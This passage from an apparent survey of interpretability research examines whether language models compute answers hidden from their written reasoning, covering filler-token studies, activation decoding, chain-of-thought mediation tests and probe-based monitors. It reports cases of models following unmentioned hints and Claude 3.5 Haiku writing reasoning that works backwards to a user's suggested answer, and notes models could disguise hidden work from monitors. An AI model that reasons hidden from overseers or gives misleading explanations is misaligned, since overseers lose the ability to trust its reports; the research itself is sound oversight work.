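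These models might have been unable to use filler in principle, or they might not have learned to. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use it. The paper's main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

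A list of twelve strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, and dots allow the model to divide up the work:

1. Each dot attends to one pair of strings and adds them.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third string that brings its sum to zero.
3. The final position checks whether any dot found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch, with and without filler dots. On lists of twelve, the version with dots scored 100%. The version without dots scored 66%, which they describe as near random, even though they trained it for five times as long. To check that the first version was using the dots, they froze its lower layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available.

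This was hard for the model to learn, and half the training examples had to show the pair sums written out in place of the dots. A model trained only on examples with dots reached about 71% on lists of fourteen, no better than a model with no dots. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either, because dots add token positions but no layers and so cannot imitate such reasoning.

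In complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve when its depth is fixed but its width can grow with the input. Pfau and colleagues note that adding dots widens the circuit without deepening it, so the model stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of dots grows only polynomially with the input. A long enough written chain of thought can take the model outside TC⁰. Dots can still help with problems in TC⁰ that require trying many combinations. For a question of the form "are there k items among these n such that...", about nᵏ dots would be enough to give every combination its own column.

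Another approach was to give models a special pause token. According to Brauer and colleagues, models trained with these tokens throughout pretraining improved on a range of benchmarks, but results were mixed when the tokens were added only in fine-tuning.

By 2025, some commercial models could benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite results for several versions of Gemini and Claude. In the most striking one, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. The three hops have to happen one after another, but they must fit within Gemini's layers, because it could already answer some of these questions without filler. Extra columns might make each hop more reliable without allowing a longer chain, so the result need not conflict with the theory.

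### The gains in open models

Brauer and colleagues studied two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because nobody outside Google can look at Gemini's activations. They used four kinds of question, each of which required the model to work out at least one intermediate value. The prompt contained five solved examples with filler, followed by the new question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The table gives accuracy without filler and with the filler that worked well.

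| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50; cad = 2 bec − 21; what is 2 cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

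The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version. This task matters most for detection because the model doesn't have to recall any facts. In the example, it starts from 50, the only one of these values in the prompt, and must compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129.

Filler tokens raised DeepSeek's score on the sum of two facts by three points, but they changed about 9% of its answers from wrong to right. They must therefore also have changed a good many from right to wrong.

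Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally on the first task. Scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse, and very long filler helped less than moderate amounts. Filler placed before the question did not help. Some models gained little even with filler in the right place. Qwen 3 480B, for example, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

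Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on the sum of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. The model produced the filler itself in the required format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

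### Following the values across the dots

Without filler, the share of attention that DeepSeek's answer position put on the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4% at the same layer, while a row of ten dots received 13% and a row of a hundred received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues call this a relay from question to filler to answer. With or without filler, most of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and solved examples.

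Attention weights don't reveal what information passes along this route, so the researchers applied the logit lens to every cell above the filler. For the sum of two facts, they recorded how often the highest-ranked number was exactly the first atomic number, the second, or their sum. With ten dots, on questions DeepSeek answered correctly, each value was most readable in a different place:

| Value | Best position | Layer | Top-ranked number matches |
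|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 79% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88% |

The label "Filler:" is as uninformative as the dots because it is also the same in every prompt. The sum is most readable at the answer position, so the model probably does much of the addition there, using the two numbers it has stored at earlier positions.

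When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, the two atomic numbers were usually still readable, but their sum was almost absent. The sum was one of the two highest-scoring numbers for 22% of correct answers and only 2% of wrong ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. On this task, then, the models' errors mostly came from failing to add numbers they had already recalled. The models failed differently on some questions about capitals, where the name of the city was often missing from the activations.

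On the equations, the researchers compared DeepSeek's activations with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in successively higher layers, following the order of the calculation. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that the dots gave DeepSeek more room for a calculation it already did in a single pass, as the grid would lead us to expect. But the comparison covers only one task and relies on visual inspection of averaged maps, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the two algorithms differ.

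### Moving the dots between questions

The researchers used KV-cache transplants to test whether the answer depends on the values computed at the dots. Suppose the model is working out the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the transplanted values come from the same question about carbon, whose answer is 68. If the values at the dots encode the atomic number, the transplant should make 68 more likely.

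In the next table, the rank is the position of the donor's answer among all tokens the model might produce. The last column gives the share of cases where the model switched completely to the donor's answer.

| Task on DeepSeek V3 | Pairs of questions | Rank before → after | Full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6% |
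| Sum of two facts, first fact changed, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7% |

The large changes in rank show that the dots carry information specific to the question and that the answer position uses it. But ranks can exaggerate an effect, because a token can rise from 96th place to 11th and still have a tiny probability. Full switches are a more demanding test, and they were rare. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but usually to a number other than the answer to the question the transplant came from.

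One reason may be that the answer position can still attend directly to the original question, so it receives two conflicting values. Consistent with this, the share of full switches on the first task rose to 22% when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the original one incorrectly. The dots are therefore probably not the only source of the answer.

The test on the sum of two facts also shows where the information is. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the filler positions where the first atomic number was the top-ranked number in more than 15% of examples. They found 12 among 53 positions, a total that includes the label and other surrounding tokens. Transplanting only those 12 improved the rank of the donor's answer by 65 places, or 93% of the 70 places gained by transplanting the whole row. Transplanting the other 41 improved it by only 12 places and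 never produced a full switch. The two gains sum to more than 70 places because the effects are not additive.

For the second atomic number, 16 positions recovered 85% of the effect. So the logit lens had found the positions that mattered most, which is good evidence that it decoded information the model used. Showing only that a number was readable would not have established this.

### Decoding without knowing the answer

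So far the researchers knew which values to look for. An overseer often would not. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that requires no labelled examples and no training:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, where it is more reliable. In each cell, subtract every token's average probability over all the examples. This removes tokens that are always prominent, such as those related to the format of the prompt.
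3. Add up each token's remaining scores over all the layers and filler positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In one sample list, the highest-scoring token is the Chinese word for boron. "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ" come soon after, along with irrelevant words such as "filler". Anyone who knows the periodic table could guess that the question was about boron and neptunium, whose atomic numbers are 5 and 93. These add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may be a trace of the calculation.

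The researchers used two Claude models as judges, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For the sum of two facts, both atomic numbers had to be in the top two.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
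| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of an unstated name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of an unstated name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Recovery ranges from 35 to 85% without a judge and from 82 to 94% with the better judge. When the hidden variable in the equations was not ranked first, the top-ranked number was the next step of the same calculation two thirds of the time.

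An overseer using this procedure would have to get some choices right, such as whether to subtract the average. With dots as filler, subtracting it raised Sonnet's recovery on the sum of two facts from 74% to 82%. With counting as filler, it sometimes made results worse, because the digits it removed could also be the numbers the model was working with.

### What the judge adds

To test whether the judge did well by guessing what such questions usually contain, the researchers gave it the list from a different question of the same kind. Its success rate fell to around 1%, so it must get its information from the list for the particular question.

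But the list can help the judge either by containing the hidden number or by containing clues from which the judge can work it out. Two further controls on the sum of two facts separate these possibilities. Removing all the words and leaving only numbers reduced Sonnet's recovery from 82% to 36% for DeepSeek and from 90% to 73% for Kimi, about the same as with no judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones reduced it to 39% for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi.

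Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list, using the words as a guide. That is largely right, but in the second control Sonnet still found both atomic numbers in 28 to 39% of cases when neither was in the list. It must have inferred them from the names of the elements. For this task those names are part of the question, so reading "boron" above the dots shows only that the model copied a word. The judge, not the model, would then be recalling that boron is number 5. The random numbers may also have misled the judge, in which case the control understates how much the judge could infer.

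The figures without a judge are therefore safer evidence of what the model itself computed. The equations are the best example, because the judge could infer nothing from their invented variable names, yet the hidden variable's value was still among the top two numbers 82% of the time. It was among the top five 95% of the time, compared with only 22% for the number given in the prompt, so DeepSeek was evidently not just copying the prompt into the dots.

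The researchers describe their procedure as unsupervised, but it needs many prompts with the same format to compute the average it subtracts. For the sums, the judge's instructions also specified that it should look for two numbers. Because the scores are added up over all positions, the final list includes values from a calculation but doesn't show how they are related. An overseer who found 100, 79, 158 and 129 in the list could probably guess the equations, but a less regular calculation would be much harder to reconstruct.

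Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, in which each hidden step is a number or a name and the model has no reason to conceal it. The logit lens can miss a computation that does not resemble any token in the vocabulary. A goal or an intention to deceive might leave only indirect clues, and a model could also learn to make its hidden work look like harmless activity. On DeepSeek's sums, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens found the values in the same cells with almost the same accuracy. The researchers had compressed DeepSeek's weights to save memory, but a higher-precision version gave similar results on the same task.

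### Uneven gains across models

A second study published the same month gives reasons to be careful about what filler does. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including several that are available only through an interface. They compared accuracy with no filler and after counting from 1 to 100, on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. Here are seven of the models:

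| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

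The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and did so in about 90% of outputs when it had to generate the counting itself. The researchers discarded these answers, and this tended to remove the harder problems. They could prevent written reasoning in Opus 4.5 by starting the model's reply for it, but Opus 4.6's interface did not allow this.

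The kind of filler also mattered more than in the other study. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, from Fibonacci numbers to lists of animals. On multiplication, the kinds that most harmed Qwen3-235B when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. Filler can also change how a model behaves, as well as how much it can compute. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 91% to almost nothing because the model stopped following the required format and wrote very long replies.

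The researchers also found that filler can help a model follow a simple secondary instruction alongside its main task.

Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler had little success. Reinforcement learning made the model better at multiplication, but it still gained nothing significant from filler on 10,000 test problems. Imitating Claude's filler did not help either. The filler contains no trace of the computation that made it useful to Claude, so another model could not learn that computation by copying the filler.

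### Early layers

Baherwani and colleagues studied how filler works inside Qwen3-235B, using a task in which the model counts the variables in a short piece of code. Accuracy improved a lot when the filler was a list of animals but only a little when it was Fibonacci numbers. They ran the model with each filler, then patched the activations from the animal tokens into the Fibonacci run at all filler positions at once. An effect of 1 means the patch recovered the entire difference in accuracy between the two fillers.

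| Layer | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The study concludes that the benefit arises in the early layers. However, a large effect at layer 0 is nearly guaranteed. The activations there contain little more than the words themselves, so patching in the animals' activations is almost the same as changing the filler back to animals. The decline at higher layers is more informative. By layer 70 the patch no longer helps, so later positions must already have received the information they use from lower layers.

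This experiment also cannot show that the filler carried information about the code. Patching traces whatever differs between two runs, and these runs had the same code but different filler. The useful difference could be something general, such as a change in how the model attends to the rest of the prompt. In their transplants, Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and changed the question, so their results do show that the filler carried information about the question.

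A probe gives some indirect evidence of question-specific content in Qwen as well. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the activations over the filler and trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from them. At layer 75, the classifier was correct 70% of the time with animals as filler, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler, against a chance level of 20%. This shows only that information about the answer was present, and they acknowledge that the model may not have used it.

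### When filler cannot see the question

In their most surprising experiment, the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. On four-digit multiplication, with counting as filler and no solved examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler, and 60.7% with blocked filler. The average log-probability of the right answer, which is more sensitive to small changes, rose by about the same amount with both kinds of filler. In a separate comparison with a lower baseline, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler.

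Under the block, the filler's activations cannot depend on the question. The model computes the same keys and values at the filler tokens whether it has to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 or any other pair of numbers. Even a perfect decoder would therefore find no information about the problem there, yet the filler still improves accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how attention is distributed or where the answer falls in the sequence. For example, some attention heads could put excess weight on the filler, where it does no harm, and so reduce interference in the answer column.

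Higher accuracy with filler tokens doesn't by itself show that the model used them to reason. The model may have done all its reasoning at the question and answer positions, with the filler only improving the conditions for that reasoning. Researchers who count such gains as hidden reasoning would overestimate how much reasoning the filler contains, and might then blame their tools for failing to decode it.

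The transplants on DeepSeek still show directly that information above the dots affects the answer, but they don't show that this information accounts for DeepSeek's gains in accuracy. A model could do some of its work above the dots simply because they are there, and gain accuracy for another reason.

Filler tokens placed before the question can't attend to it, because attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from such filler, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 1.6 points on multiplication, compared with 8.9 when similar filler came after the question. Access to the question therefore seems to matter for these models, but the comparison is imperfect because moving the filler also changes the distance between question and answer.

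A more direct test would be to stop the dots from attending to the question while DeepSeek V3 solves equations, a task on which filler roughly doubles its accuracy, from about 31% to 61%. If accuracy fell back to about 31%, the gain would have to depend on information that the dots get from the question. Even then, part of the gain might come from the dots holding copies of the question, since repeating the question several times helps some models about as much as filler does. Neither team reports this experiment.

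## Can tracing show that the written reasoning did not produce the answer?

When a model writes only a row of dots, the reasoning is obviously missing from the text. It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning produced the answer when a model writes several sensible paragraphs that lead to it, like the model that derived option B because a professor favoured it.

Researchers first tested whether the written reasoning produced the answer by altering the text. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* recounts a 2023 experiment in which some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after a researcher shifted a number in the written working by up to 3. The models may have ignored the working, or they may have read it and corrected the error. Intervening on the activations leaves the text unchanged and can also locate the layers in which the answer still depends on the text.

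### Disturbing the reasoning tokens

The test compares two kinds of damage:

1. Run the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer, and record the log-probability it gives the answer.
2. In one layer, replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and record how far the log-probability drops.
3. Do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

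The third step is to patch random tokens as a control, because almost any patch disrupts the model to some degree. If this causes as large a drop as patching the reasoning tokens did in step 2, we can't infer anything about the reasoning from that drop.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turn this comparison into a score for each layer, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). With D for the drop from patching the reasoning tokens and C for the average drop from the control patches,

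CMI = max(0, D − C) / max(D + C, 0.001)

A patch that makes the answer more likely counts as a drop of zero, and the CMI is zero if D + C is below 0.0001. A CMI of 1 means only the reasoning tokens mattered. The bypass score is 1 − CMI.

Suppose that patching the reasoning in layer 20 lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and the control patches lower it by 0.5. The index is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. Drops of 0.02 and 0.005 also give 0.6, even though the reasoning hardly affects the answer in that case. The index compares the reasoning tokens with other tokens but does not measure how strongly the answer depends on either.

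Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested eleven fairly small models on yes-or-no questions from a dataset called StrategyQA. Here are seven of them, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Layers in model | Mean CMI | Layers with CMI above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 32 | 0.123 | All |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32 | 0.082 | 21 to 31, and nine lower ones |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.056 | 0 to 8, 26 and 27 |
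| DialoGPT-large | 36 | 0.014 | 0 to 2 |
| phi-4 | 40 | 0.007 | 3 to 5, and 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.001 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.000 | None |

In most of the models, the effect was confined to a few layers, and these layers varied widely between models. Model size did not predict the effect. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and the researchers suggest that the smaller model's training on reasoning explains the difference.

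A low index in a late layer is weak evidence that the model bypassed the written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may already have carried the information from the reasoning to later tokens, so patching its original position comes too late to change the answer. Patching the title "Superstition" in layer 30 had little effect for the same reason. Only an index near zero in every layer, as in Qwen3-4B, gives good reason to suspect that the model ignored the text.

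### How far the index carries

Even for Qwen3-4B, the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in use, because the experiment tested whether models use reasoning that someone else wrote. The prompts contained facts, a breakdown of the question and supporting evidence, all taken from the dataset. The experiment also used only 20 questions. Two of the eleven models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column, which suggests a copying error.

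The patches are also questionable. According to the paper's description, each reasoning token receives the activation from the same position in the prompt without reasoning. But that prompt is much shorter, and the line with the final answer comes right after the question. The first few reasoning tokens would therefore receive activations from the answer line, and most of the others would have no counterpart. Giving the model the answer this way could raise the answer's probability, and the index records any increase as no effect.

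The control has the opposite fault. Some of the random tokens lie in the question. Attention runs only from left to right, so their activations are the same with or without the reasoning that follows. Replacing them changes nothing, which makes the control drop too small and any index above zero too high.

Two further experiments have similar problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost everywhere. But the only reasoning text in those prompts was the phrase "Let's think step by step", so there was no explanation to bypass. On school arithmetic, the index ranged from 0 on five of 20 problems to 0.87 on another. The researchers ran this test only on DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model whose probability for the right answer was below 1% on every problem without the working. The supplied working includes the result, so a high index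 may just mean that the model copied it.

The idea behind the index is better than this evidence for it. A stronger test would use reasoning that the model wrote itself and replace its activations with those from the model's reasoning about a second question of the same form, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. If the answer then moved towards the second question's answer, the model must have been using the reasoning.

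### Moving written working into a direct answer

Patching in the other direction tests whether activations from written reasoning are enough to produce the answer in a run without it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 arithmetic word problems. They saved each model's activations as it solved a problem step by step. They then gave it the same problem with instructions to reply only with the final number, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one saved from the written reasoning at the same layer. The model then generated text as usual.

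| Share of problems | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written working | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes problems that the model got wrong in its written reasoning. For Llama, at least one patch succeeded on all but six of these problems. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations can hold enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

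In that row, however, a problem counts as solved if any patch works. The researchers tried patching every token of the working in about half the layers, so 200 tokens of working in a 32-layer model give about 3,200 attempts. Individual patches succeeded much less often, about 20 to 33% of the time in Llama, depending on the layer. When the original working was wrong, the median problem had a success rate of only 8%.

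It also matters what the model did after a successful patch. The instruction to give only a number often stopped working, and the model wrote out its steps anyway. For Llama, the success rate depended heavily on this:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full working in words | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One brief step | 36.6% |
| Just the answer | 10.8% |

When Llama gave just the answer after a patch, it was right 10.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 8.7% without any patch. Most of the benefit came from patches that led the model to write out its working. In one problem, a 20-foot bamboo grows 30 inches a day, and Llama had to find how many days it would take to reach 600 inches. Llama originally didn't subtract the starting height and answered 20. After a patch, it converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted this from 600, divided by 30 and correctly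 answered 12. The saved activation may have contained this solution, but Llama could equally have worked it out in the text it wrote after the patch.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the patch mattered. When they replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the right answer. But the content could be either specific to the problem or something general that makes the model explain its steps. Patching in activations from the working for a different problem would help distinguish these possibilities, but they report no such control.

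The positions of the successful patches support the general explanation. Activations from the first quarter of the working succeeded most often (34%, compared with 22% for the last quarter), even though few results exist by that point in the working. Patches from verbs also did better than patches from numbers. Some activations may also store answers, since when Llama gave just the answer, its accuracy rose from 9% with patches from the first quarter to 15% with patches from the last.

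Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried a more selective transfer, moving a small set of features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the right answer significantly more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Such transfers can show that activations from written reasoning are useful, but not whether a model that writes its reasoning would have reached the same answer without it.

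### When the answer becomes readable

If a model's final answer can be read from its activations at the start of a long chain of thought, the rest of the text may be unnecessary. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain of thought off at various points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

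- A probe read the activations up to that point. It learned which tokens to give more weight, since ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
- The model itself had to answer at once, without the rest of its reasoning.
- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain of thought so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

On MMLU, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and, in DeepSeek-R1, improved at almost the same rate.

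Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. The difference between the slopes was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, a clear gap even on the harder questions. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap on MMLU, presumably because they needed the reasoning to reach more of the answers.

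On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

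*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) likewise reports that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option, much like the professor's remark. They trained probes that could predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would follow the hint and then justify its choice without mentioning the hint.

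The forced answers are stronger evidence than the probes because forcing an answer removes the rest of the reasoning. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need that text to reach it. The monitor's lag, by contrast, partly reflects its instructions, which were to report whether the model had committed to an answer, not to solve the question.

### Following a concept token by token

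Boppana and colleagues tracked an answer, but researchers can track any concept for which they have a probe. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. They applied the probes after every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, and called the resulting sequence of probabilities a probe trajectory.

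Reading one token at a time did not work well, because the probability jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers therefore kept a running maximum. If z(i) is the probe's internal vector for token i, the prediction at token t uses

max[ z(1), z(2), …, z(t) ]

with the maximum taken separately for each number in the vector. They then described each trajectory by features such as its trend, its variability and its final level, and trained a second classifier on these.

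Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 50%. The probes averaged 92.5% with the running maximum and 72% with single tokens. The best of three language models that judged the chains of thought scored between 75% and 88%, depending on the model under test.

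In 3 to 12% of cases, the chain of thought looked safe but the response was harmful, so reading the chain of thought would not reveal the problem. The internal methods caught roughly 40% of these cases at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Using the shape of the trajectory did not significantly improve detection of these cases over a single measurement of the whole sequence.

Trajectories helped most when the original probe transferred badly to new data. Where the probe scored below 70%, trajectories added 21.7 points on average. Some of this gain may be recalibration. For one model, the original probe scored 31% on a new dataset, meaning it usually ranked harmful cases below harmless ones. Just reversing its output would have raised the score to 69%, and the second classifier could learn to do this from its own training examples.

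The same approach could predict errors in mathematics almost as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it. The probe may have detected that the problem was hard, or of a type the model often gets wrong, so this result doesn't mean that the model had already reached a wrong answer by then. Without an intervention, a trajectory that predicts the outcome doesn't show that the text had no part in producing it.

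### Why an early answer does not make the text idle

A model can change its answer while reasoning. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote about the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The reasoning that mattered therefore came after the probe had reached 90%.

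A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so you can't tell from the final answer alone whether the model really checked. Across many MMLU questions, changes of mind in the text were a fairly good sign of real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout. It was less clear whether the written change of mind or the shift in the probe's favoured answer came first. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider in writing after the shift, at least on MMLU, while GPT-OSS tended to do so before it. These patterns depended on the definition of a shift, but the GPT-OSS pattern is what we would expect if writing sometimes changes the model's answer.

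Cutting the text short also lowers accuracy slightly. If DeepSeek-R1 stopped when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU, it would use 68% fewer tokens and keep 97% of its accuracy. So most of the text was unnecessary for most questions, but the model still needed it for some, and the average doesn't show which ones.

The model may also have to write an early answer down before its lower layers can use it, as with Stevie Wonder's name. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* applies this point to hints. A model that has to convert the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal may need to write out the conversion before it can use the result, 419,430. Mentioning that a user suggested an answer supplies no such intermediate result. A hint can therefore push the reasoning in one direction and go unmentioned while the written steps still help produce the answer.

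Xu and colleagues, whose step-by-step influence maps appeared earlier, also found signs that models use their written steps. They changed the attention in the lower layers so that a minimum share went to the question or earlier reasoning, and in the upper layers they carried a summary of each step's activations into the next step. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming rose in all the models they tested. It is hard to see why better access to the written steps would help if the models did not use them, although the changes might also have helped in some unrelated way.

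Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning is a separate question from whether that reasoning is faithful. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* cites the argument that the sequence "question, then text, then answer" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful explanation. For example, a model could work out a sum internally and then accurately describe the steps it used, even though its answer did not depend on the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that any verbal account of a highly parallel computation must leave things out, so omitting a hint does not by itself make the account unfaithful. This is a reasonable defence of an incomplete explanation, but it is less convincing when the omitted hint decided the answer, because the overseer then lacks the most important fact.

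### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An answer can also follow from written reasoning that is misleading. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down. They also told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude cannot easily calculate such a cosine without tools. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4, the user's answer.

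The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. An attribution graph traced the 0.8 to a path that combined the user's 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 4 divided by 5, the number that would make the result 4. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the model carries out the steps it writes and cases in which it makes up a value with no regard for the truth.

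Disturbing the reasoning tokens might not reveal anything wrong here. Once Claude has written 0.8, it may well use that number to get 4, in which case the answer depends on the reasoning and the CoT Mediation Index could be high. The deception, if we can call it that, is in how the model arrived at 0.8. Finding it requires tracing the written steps back to the prompt, as well as the answer back to the written steps. The graph did this without anyone having to guess the mechanism first. If the graph is right, the model should write 0.6 when the user claims to get 3 instead, which is easy to check.

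This is the clearest case so far of tracing that exposes a misleading explanation, because the trace identifies the unstated step and contradicts a specific line of the text. But it covers only one short prompt, containing a number the researchers had planted. Like the graph for Dallas and Austin, the trace also describes a simplified stand-in for the model.

### Compared with simply reading the text

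A tool that looks inside the model is only worth using if it finds something a careful reader would miss. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks to test this, using reasoning from Qwen3-32B and, for one task, responses from Gemma 3 27B. They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, given the text with or without a few solved examples, and with a simple classifier that uses only which words appear in the text and how distinctive they are.

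On seven of the tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. Guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that always answers yes scores 0. "New data" in the table means the method learned from a different kind of question than the ones it was tested on.

| Task | What did best |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Probes, by a wide margin |
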